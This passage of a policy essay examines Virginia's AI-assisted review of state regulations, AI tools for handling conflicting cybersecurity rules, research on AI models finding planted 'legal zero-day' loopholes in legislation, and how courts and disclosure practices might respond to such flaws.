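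Reeve Bull, who ran the office in charge of the review, explains in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* that the AI compared each regulation with the statute it cites and sorted the regulation's requirements into mandatory and discretionary ones. A $100 fee is mandatory if the statute sets that amount, but the amount is discretionary if the statute only requires the agency to charge a fee. AI can flag a regulation that charges $200 when the statute allows $100, or one that relies on a repealed statute. The review also estimated the regulations' costs and benefits and compared the regulations with other states' rules.

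The *End of Administration Report* (2026) from Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management gives the results of the governor's whole four-year campaign, which included the AI review late on. The table compares these results with the situation when the governor signed the order.

| | July 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory requirements "streamlined" | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Words cut from guidance documents | 47.9% | 49.7% |

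About three-quarters of the streamlining came before the order, and agencies may have made some of the later changes without help from AI. The AI tool had little effect on guidance documents. It usually suggested shortening a document by 10% to 50%, but the agencies had made nearly all their cuts by deleting whole documents. Many agencies told the office they wanted to act on more of the suggestions but had run out of time.

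A good part of the total of 119,784 "streamlined" requirements also appears to consist of rules that are still in force in some form. Two of the 66 agencies, for housing and transport, account for about three-quarters of the total. The housing department had judged 98.5% of its requirements critical to health, safety and welfare, so it measured savings instead. It estimated that Virginia's changes to a national building code saved $24,102 on a new house, or 25.7% of what regulation is thought to add to the price, and the office gave it partial credit for this.

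Agencies also eliminated more than 57,000 requirements in outside documents, such as industry standards, that their regulations had made binding. Often nobody was enforcing those documents any more. Cary Coglianese, who directs a University of Pennsylvania programme on regulation, told VPM News that a quarter or a third of the pages may be ones "that nobody reads anymore", so cutting them may bring little economic benefit.

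Figures on how many contradictions the tool found, and how many were real, are hard to find. The office does attribute some false positives to incomplete citations. Each section of Virginia's regulations cites at least one statute as its authority, but the citations are often incomplete and almost never include federal law. The AI then has to search all state and federal law for the missing authority, which is slow and tends to produce false positives. The office recommends that agencies add full citations, which would also make the AI's findings easier to check, as Germany's citation rule does.

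The outside documents are a problem for reviewers too. The office counted 476 of them and found no link for 42%. Some are out of print and others are under copyright, so the public may have to pay to read them. If an audit reports that a regulation conflicts with a standard the public can't obtain, nobody outside the agency can confirm the conflict.

### Contradictory, outdated or merely optional

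Descriptions of the Virginia review differ on what the AI looks for. The governor's announcement mentions regulations that contradict a statute. His spokesman told Fox News that the AI compares regulations with "what is actually required by statute" to identify redundancies. Those are different searches, because a regulation may go well beyond what a statute requires without contradicting it, and legislatures often give agencies powers so that they can add such detail. The headline of Reason's *Virginia Is Using AI To Identify Illegal and Redundant Regulations* includes both.

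A reviewer needs the two texts and a witness case to confirm a contradiction, but someone has to know facts outside the law to confirm that a rule is outdated, such as whether a city still has newspaper racks. A reviewer can confirm from the statute that a requirement is optional, but that isn't a reason to drop it.

Bull's favourite part of the tool was the comparison with other states, which he called its "most revolutionary aspect", according to Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to ‘supercharge’ streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025). His example was the 1,000 hours of training that Virginia requires of barbers and cosmetologists, when another state might require 800. Suppose a statute tells a licensing board to set training standards that protect customers' health, and the board chooses 1,000 hours. An auditor could put several questions to an AI system:

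| Question | Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule contradict the statute? | No | Leave it alone |
| Does the statute require 1,000 hours? | No, the board chose the number | The board could lower it |
| Does any other state require less? | Yes, one requires 800 | Lower it |
| Does any other state require more? | Yes, one requires 1,200 | Raise it |
| Do barbers with less training injure more customers? | Nobody has checked | Find out first |

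All five answers may be correct, and a reviewer could verify each one, but choosing which question to ask is a policy decision. Virginia's review covered versions of the first three. Route Fifty notes that the comparison could also reveal states that require too little training, but an office with a reduction target has little reason to look for them.

In July 2025, before the tool had finished its work, Youngkin said he wanted to cut another 10% of requirements with the help of AI. Such a target makes little sense for contradictions, because nobody knows in advance how many there are. A target for optional rules is much easier to meet, since there are so many to choose from.

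A target can also affect how an agency repairs a real conflict. The best solution for the care-home doors is probably an extra sentence exempting alarm-controlled locks. Deleting the fire rule or the dementia rule would also end the conflict, and would earn the agency more credit under a system that counts requirements. The pressure to delete is even stronger under a 2025 order by President Trump, which requires federal agencies to eliminate ten regulations for every new one (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, 2025). An agency under that order has a good reason to use a list of conflicts to choose which rules to delete.

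Bull's proposals for federal regulations show how a policy aim can enter a question that sounds purely legal. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. Bull suggests that an AI system could look for regulations based on an obscure or vague provision, then flag those that impose "huge net economic costs" or appear controversial from a scan of the web or social media. But a regulation with huge net benefits can be just as significant and need the same permission, and this filter would miss it unless it was also controversial.

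Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, told VPM News that the founders believed AI could "supplant the unelected administrative state" and carry out the will of elected officials. Voters may well want fewer regulations, and an elected governor is entitled to use AI to find rules to cut. That becomes a problem when the government presents optional rules as if the AI had found mistakes in them. Publishing the exact questions put to the AI, and listing contradictions separately from other findings, would let outsiders see which changes the law requires and which the government has chosen.

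Outsiders also have to pay attention. VPM News contacted prominent environmental and housing groups, several Democratic lawmakers and a member of the state's Administrative Law Commission, and none was following the effort.

### Could AI make conflicting rules tolerable?

Companies often answer to several cybersecurity regulators at once. In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, Healey and Pearl (2026) call the cost of coping with all these regulators' rules the "harmonization tax". It comes from rules that are duplicative, conflicting, misaligned, overly detailed or burdensome. They argue that AI will remove much of this cost, particularly where rules are duplicative or burdensome, and that most of the savings don't depend on the most advanced systems. They still want governments to harmonise the rules, but they think this is less important now than it has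 ever been.

The argument is convincing for duplicates. Suppose a bank has to report a computer break-in to one regulator within 36 hours and to another within 72, on different forms. Software can fill in both forms from the same records, and the bank can comply with both rules by sending them within 36 hours. Regulators might need years to agree on a single form, which would then save the bank little.

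Suppose one rule requires the bank to tell its customers within 72 hours, while another forbids it to tell anyone until the police have finished investigating. AI can help the bank notice the conflict early and draft a request for an exemption. But it can't help the bank comply with both rules, and if no exemption arrives in time, the bank has to choose which one to break. The regulators can then decide whether to punish it. Healey and Pearl's strongest claim is about duplicative and burdensome rules, so this example limits their argument more than it refutes it.

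Even harmless duplicate rules can later conflict. If one regulator changes the definition of a break-in and the other doesn't, the same event may count under one rule and not the other. Compliance software could hide the change by using one definition for both forms. Since language models often make the same mistakes, many banks might use the wrong definition at once.

Software that makes compliance cheaper may also weaken the pressure for reform. Large companies are well placed to lobby for simpler rules, but they may stop bothering once software handles the paperwork. Small firms without the software, and members of the public who try to read the rules themselves, would still face the same rules. A regulator with limited time should fix incompatible duties first and could reasonably leave duplicates until last.

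### Exploiting the law

Drafters can use a list of conflicts to repair the law, but a company or a hostile government can use the same list to exploit it. *Human Indignity* (2018) warned of "zero-day law exploits". In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's developer, who has had zero days to fix it. Schneier discussed AI systems that hack the legal system in a 2021 essay and in his 2022 book *A Hacker's Mind*.

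Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, define the legal version more strictly. It must be a new discovery about how the law works, come from outside the legal system, take effect without a lawsuit or other legal process, cause serious disruption, and take weeks or months to repair. Their main example is Australia's constitution, which has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 people realised that several members held a second citizenship, often without knowing it, because of other countries' laws. The Deputy Prime Minister lost his seat, the government's majority was in danger, and the crisis lasted about 18 months. (He left parliament only after a ruling by Australia's High Court, so the example doesn't fit the requirement about lawsuits very well.)

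The researchers tested whether AI could find such flaws by having lawyers plant them in real legislation. In one case, a lawyer slightly narrowed some technical definitions. The new wording looked natural but legalized a range of conduct that the act was meant to prohibit. Each flaw took a lawyer three to ten hours to prepare. The researchers told the models to act as reviewers for Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel and look for serious loopholes before the law took effect. A model that does this well would presumably also be good at finding loopholes for people who want to exploit them.

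The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the flaw 10% of the time. Diakopoulos (2026) notes in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* that there were only nine puzzles. Every model failed on the same four. The models had no internet access or other tools, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The 10% is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do now.

Ringe and Folkerts have since used language models to find faults in real German law, including the regulation that cites the wrong subsection. They warn that cheap legal reasoning could endanger how legal systems function, and that lawmakers may have to make legislation much harder to exploit, perhaps by using advanced AI themselves. They published only faults that they believed would not cause serious harm if exploited.

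### Will the courts cope?

One reply to this warning is that judges, unlike computers, can interpret a badly drafted rule in light of its purpose instead of applying it exactly as written. A company whose business depended on a misplaced comma would therefore be taking a large risk. Courts can also limit the damage by leaving an invalid rule in force for a time, as Germany's constitutional court did with the rule on keeping hens.

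Ringe and Folkerts accept that courts stop most exploits through interpretation. But such flaws have rarely come to light, and they worry that AI could change this. Suppose courts defeat 95% of attempts. If people try 20 exploits a year, one succeeds. If AI raises the number to 2,000, 100 succeed and the courts have 2,000 cases to hear, so the damage and the workload grow a hundredfold even though the success rate stays the same.

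Interpretation also works better on some flaws than on others. A judge has plenty of room to decide what "at all times" means for a fire exit, but less when the constitution requires a regulation to cite a particular provision and the regulation cites a different one. The Australian court applied the ban on dual citizens strictly, although many of those affected had not known they held a second citizenship. A court also usually acts only after someone has used the flaw, which may be too late if, for instance, a company has already moved its money abroad.

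The reply is a good reason not to expect a legal system to collapse because someone finds a loophole, but it is less reassuring if someone finds many formal defects at once. Nobody seems to have measured what share of legal exploits courts defeat, and that share probably varies a good deal between countries and areas of law.

### Whom to tell first

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually report it privately to the developer and publish it later, often after 90 days, so that the developer can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. This approach is harder to apply to law. Sadler and Sherburn point out that developers can release software fixes quickly, while fixing a law often requires a long legislative process. That process is also public, so people can learn of a loophole from the bill that closes it weeks or months before the bill takes effect. One advantage of law is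 that a fix applies to everyone on the same day, whereas many people never install software updates.

Some legal flaws are quicker to fix. A government that cited the wrong legal authority for a regulation can reissue it with the right one. Reissuing the German regulation on occupational diseases would require the Bundesrat's consent, but not a new statute.

Keeping a legal flaw secret also does harm that keeping a software flaw secret usually doesn't. If a regulation is void, people may be paying fines or losing benefits under it, and they need to know about the flaw to challenge it. Withholding the finding protects the public from anyone who would exploit the flaw, but it also shields the government from justified claims. Publishing such a finding early seems right unless the likely harm to others is severe.

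When publishing a finding would be dangerous, an auditor could tell the responsible ministry first and set a date for releasing it. Meanwhile, the auditor could publish the number of withheld findings and let an independent lawyer inspect them. Without something like this, readers have to take withheld findings on trust. For example, they can look up the German regulation in Ringe and Folkerts's published findings but can't check any faults the two kept back.

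Governments also need to control who else has the findings. A contractor that compares all of a state's regulations with its statutes will learn about weaknesses that would interest many of its other clients. The contract should therefore specify who may keep the results and how they may use them.

Flaws in draft legislation are much easier to handle because drafters can remove them before anyone can exploit them. Diakopoulos urges governments to scan new drafts as well as existing law. But scanning a draft alone would miss many conflicts. For example, a new fire regulation for care homes may be consistent in itself but require operators to unlock a door that an older regulation requires them to lock.
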